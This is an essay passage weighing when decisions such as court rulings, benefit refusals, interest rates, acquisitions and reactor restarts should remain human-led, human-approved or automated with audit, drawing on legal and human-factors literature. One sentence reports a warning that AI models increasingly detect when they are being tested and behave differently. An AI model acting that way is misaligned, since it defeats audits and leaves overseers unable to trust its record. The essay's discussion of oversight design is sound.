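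Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, takes almost the opposite view, that we should judge the output and ignore the method. He proposes a contest in which a panel of experts compares a computer's work with that of, say, ten average professionals, without knowing which is which. For judges, the panel would compare how persuasive the written opinions are. If judges consistently adopted opinions drafted by AI assistants, it would make sense to promote the assistants to judge. Volokh worries more about hacking than about legitimacy, though he accepts that appointing AI judges would probably require constitutional amendments.

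The two sides disagree about whether a decision is legitimate because of its quality or because of who made it. A blind contest can show that an AI's rulings are as persuasive as a judge's, but it does not establish whom a defendant can hold responsible for a bad one. However, American federal judges serve for life and almost never lose their jobs over a mistaken ruling. In practice, defendants rely instead on published reasons and the right to appeal, and a court could offer both with an AI judge.

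Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, predicted that the accuracy reason would "wear thin" and looked for a stronger one. They argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror could one day be the defendant, and knowing this affects the juror's decision. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. The argument also fits juries better than most governing bodies, since a central banker, for example, is unlikely to be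 among those who lose their jobs because of an interest rate decision.

People could also exercise their authority by writing the rules. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a country where elected legislators write the laws and an AI applies them and can tell people in advance how it would rule. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly allows people to delegate routine decisions, provided that people or institutions keep the power to set and revise the purposes and standards behind them. Engin and colleagues object that the hardest cases are the ones the rule-makers did not foresee. These views can both be right about different cases. If parliament has said that nobody with savings above a certain limit can receive a benefit, it has already made the value choice, and applying the limit takes only arithmetic. But if a claimant missed a deadline because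 of a breakdown, somebody still has to decide whether to excuse it.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers and rejects four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that takes account of fair procedure, privacy and equality. However, he would not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgements.

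The authority reason therefore still applies after the AI passes an accuracy test. People can give up that authority, for instance by changing the law, or move it to a higher level by writing rules and making a named official answer for the system. They may be reluctant to do so. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to use AI agents, participants treated how much work an AI should do as a separate question from authority over consequential decisions.

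If the aim of involving humans is accuracy, a human-approved decision can be enough, provided the reviewers catch enough errors. If the aim is authority, approval achieves little, because the better the AI gets, the less basis anyone has to question it. Engin and colleagues call this the accountability-capability paradox. A governing body that keeps a decision with humans for reasons of authority should therefore make it human-led.

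### Other criteria, and where the frameworks disagree

When neither reason settles whether a decision should stay human-led, six other questions help. The alternative to involving a person in each decision is automation with audit, in which the machine makes the decisions and people later check a sample of them.

| Question | Favours a human-led decision | Favours automation with audit |
|---|---|---|
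| Can someone undo it? | Demolishing a building | Sending a reminder letter |
| How much harm could an error do? | A patient dies | A parcel arrives late |
| How unusual is the case? | A company's first factory abroad | The thousandth car loan |
| How long is there to decide? | Weeks | Seconds |
| Will errors show in time to correct them? | After years, if at all | The same day |
| Do people need the practice? | They must take over if the AI fails | Nobody will need the skill again |

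Researchers' frameworks for dividing work between people and machines disagree most about how to treat harm. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would have people make the final decision in all high-risk operations, such as using autonomous weapons. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, rates tasks by how structured they are, how easily people can check the output, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed on that kind of task. Low-risk tasks can reach the highest of its four tiers of autonomy, but high-risk tasks cannot go above the second, even if the AI has a long record of success.

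The potential for serious harm is, on its own, a weak reason to keep a decision human-led. If the AI makes fewer errors than a person, high stakes are a reason to use it. Harm matters more in combination with the other criteria, because an organisation can rarely test an AI on enough disasters to know how often it gets them wrong.

Unfamiliar cases raise a similar problem. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers see uncertainty as a reason to keep people involved. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings recommended automating routine skilled work first and keeping people for uncertain situations. She pointed out that a few pieces of tape could make a computer mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. AI has improved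 greatly since then, and Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the human advantage on unfamiliar problems has been shrinking. The better argument for caution today is that nobody has measured the AI's error rate on a kind of case it has never seen. Nobody has measured the person's either, so a new kind of case may call for two independent judgements.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that when a decision has to be made faster than a competent reviewer can work, the machine should act without waiting for approval, within limits that people have set beforehand. A person who has four seconds to approve an action that takes ten minutes to assess can't review it properly, so the approval step only adds a formal sign-off and a delay. *Human-controllable AI* would still have a person decide if the action were high-risk, but in an emergency that decision could come too late.

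An organisation can test the AI only if errors show up in time. *HAIF* allows an AI more autonomy only on evidence from the same kind of task, collected while it had less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the general rule behind the earlier example of 300 clean memos. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of q, an organisation needs about 3/q randomly chosen cases with no errors before it skips review. In one of the paper's experiments, the acceptable rate was 4.5%, which requires about 67 error-free cases, and there were 140.

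*HAIF*'s ratings don't include skill, but Irons and colleagues advise against full automation wherever workers need to keep the ability to do the task by hand. An FAA design standard is stricter, allowing automation only if it improves performance without reducing human involvement. Applied to office work, that standard would rule out much of what AI is for. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes judging a division of work between people and AI by the ability people keep, as well as by speed and accuracy. An organisation rarely needs to reserve a whole class of decisions to keep people skilled, since they can stay in practice by making a share of them.

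None of these frameworks comes with evidence that organisations using it make better decisions. Irons and colleagues tried theirs on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation, and call this a preliminary test. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in two decades of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance. The frameworks are most useful as lists of things to consider.

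### The case against reserving decisions

Keeping a decision human-led can make it worse. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. Allowing appeals to a person can also add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which most complaints about exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers raise those marks, the number of wrong grades rises.

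Human decisions can also be slow and unkind. The law professor Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that people sometimes wait years for an official's decision. He expects the public may eventually demand machine decisions instead. Huq adds that someone who has to explain their failings to a powerful and hurried stranger may find a machine more respectful.

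Delay creates pressure to stop reserving decisions for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that people at these companies still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But at Anthropic, sessions with its AI, Claude, spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. As AI takes over the other steps, each step that still needs a person holds up more work, and a company whose rivals have removed their human steps will be tempted to do the same.

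The person may also take the blame for something they could not control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, summarises the idea, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. The paper predicts the same for a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation.

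Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people across four experiments to imagine a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human. Nyilasy and colleagues favour the explanation that people see an AI as less free to act otherwise.

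These were imagined cases, and a court or public inquiry would have more information. By contrast, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who read about an AI's moral violation saw the AI as more in the wrong, but not the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In either case, the organisation that chose the system may escape blame.

One good argument for keeping some decisions human-led is that automated decisions often rely too heavily on data that are easy to count, which changes the decision itself (Solove and Matsumi, 2024). For example, an AI tool may be very accurate, and better than staff, at predicting which tenants will pay late. But a housing office may also need to know who would become homeless, which is a harder question.

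Accuracy on past cases may also lead people to trust a system too much. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If so, a clean audit is weaker evidence of how a model will handle an unusual, high-stakes decision, and a person who can refuse to act on its analysis is a safeguard. But that person would need enough independent information to notice that something was wrong.

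The moral crumple zone is a stronger argument against human approval than against human-led decisions. An official who has read the file, had time to think and could have refused can fairly be held responsible for the result. If the organisation cannot provide those conditions, it should make a senior person responsible for the decision to use the system and stop asking junior staff to sign its output. Flint is a harder objection to answer, because finding a bad pipe is a factual question, and reserving it for people meant that some residents kept defective pipes for longer.

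### Five decisions

| Decision | Authority reason | Time available | When errors show | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a reactor after an unplanned shutdown | Moderate | Hours or days | Possibly too late | Human-led |
| Refusing a benefit | Strong | Days or weeks | If the claimant appeals | Human-led, or human-approved if one confirmed fact settles it |
| Setting an interest rate | Strong | Weeks | After a year or more | Human-led |
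| Approving an acquisition | Strong, but owners could relax it | Weeks | After several years | Human-led |
| Sorting routine alarms | Weak | Seconds | Usually within days | Automated with audit |

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically, because waiting for a person could be dangerous and an unnecessary shutdown does comparatively little harm. For a restart, waiting is the safer choice. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 a day while idle, but restarting it with the fault still present could cost far more. The crew can write down their own account of what happened, then use AI to search the logs for possible causes. Diagnosing the fault themselves also gives them practice for an emergency.

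Simulator trials with hidden faults could change this answer if AI found the cause more reliably than crews using it as an aid. If the acceptable rate of wrong restarts were 1 in 10,000, the plant's operator would need about 30,000 cases without a wrong restart to show that AI met it, far more than real shutdowns would provide. A more realistic step would be to make restarts human-approved for a few well-understood causes, such as a faulty sensor that technicians have already replaced and tested.

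**Refusing a benefit.** Engin and colleagues include welfare decisions in the non-delegable core, while Huq thinks machines could handle many of them. An agency can accept part of each view by automating grants, auditing a sample of them, and having officials review every claim the AI would refuse. If it receives 10,000 claims a month and a proper review takes 45 minutes, reviewing them all would take 7,500 hours. If the AI would refuse 15% of the claims, reviewing only those would take 1,125 hours, or about nine officials' time.

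An official should lead any refusal that depends on judgement, such as whether an illness excuses a missed appointment. If the claimant's confirmed savings are above the legal limit, an official need only approve the refusal, provided they see the bank statement itself. Without the original record, they could approve a wrong figure and not find the error, as Robodebt's staff could have done with its income averages.

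*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of America's food assistance programme, suggests that the quality of the officials' work matters as much as the AI's. When people worked only on cases the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions could reach the study's target if officials' success at correcting real errors fell from 80% to 60%, and the same number could if the AI's detection rate fell by the same amount instead. The simulation concerned wrong payments, so an agency would need its own trial for refusals, with experts deciding the same claims independently. If approved refusals were wrong more often than human-led ones, the agency should stop using approval. Good results would justify automating the purely factual refusals only if the legislature agreed and claimants could still reach an official with the power to reverse them.

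Suppose a central bank setting an interest rate scores each outcome by squaring the distance of inflation from its 2% target, then adding w times the square of how far unemployment is above normal. A lower score is better. One policy leads to 3% inflation and normal unemployment, which scores 1. Another leads to 2% inflation and unemployment two points above normal, which scores 4w. The bank should choose the first policy if w is more than 0.25. AI can improve the forecasts, but w is a judgment about how much unemployment the public should bear to bring inflation down. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists, among the things to consider before delegating any task, how far success is a matter of preference rather than fact.

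Accuracy would also be hard to establish. A committee that meets eight times a year makes only 80 decisions in a decade, and a change in the interest rate takes a year or more to have its full effect, while much else changes too. If a legislature fixed w in law, and an AI's published forecasts were more accurate than the bank's for many years, ordinary decisions could become human-approved. The committee would still have to lead in a banking crisis, when the formula leaves out most of what matters.

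**Approving an acquisition.** The authority reason protects shareholders in this case. They chose to invest and can usually sell, so they have a better claim to relax that protection than a government has to relax the protection of benefit claimants. As with other large board decisions, accuracy is hard to measure, and a bad acquisition may be very hard to undo.

A company could adapt Volokh's contest by asking an AI and its own deal team to value past acquisitions, using only the information available at the time, then comparing both sets of valuations with how the deals turned out. The company would have to choose deals whose results the AI could not have learned in training. If the AI did better on small purchases, the board could let a named executive approve the AI's recommendations below a set price. Success on small deals would be weak evidence of how the AI would do on one large enough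 to bankrupt the company, so the directors should continue to lead those decisions.

An AI should rank a plant's routine alarms without asking for approval. If the plant produces 2,000 minor alarms a day, sorting them by hand at a minute each would take more than 33 hours. The order doesn't affect anyone's rights, and staff can correct a mistake if they find it soon enough. Alarms that signal immediate danger should go straight to the operators. The AI should move minor alarms down the list without deleting them, so that auditors can check a random sample against what later broke.

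If the audit finds that the AI ranked a serious alarm too low, or the plant installs new equipment, operators should go back to approving the ranking until the AI has a clean record again. For an acceptable error rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean record means about 3,000 checks without a serious mistake, which takes a month at 100 checks a day.
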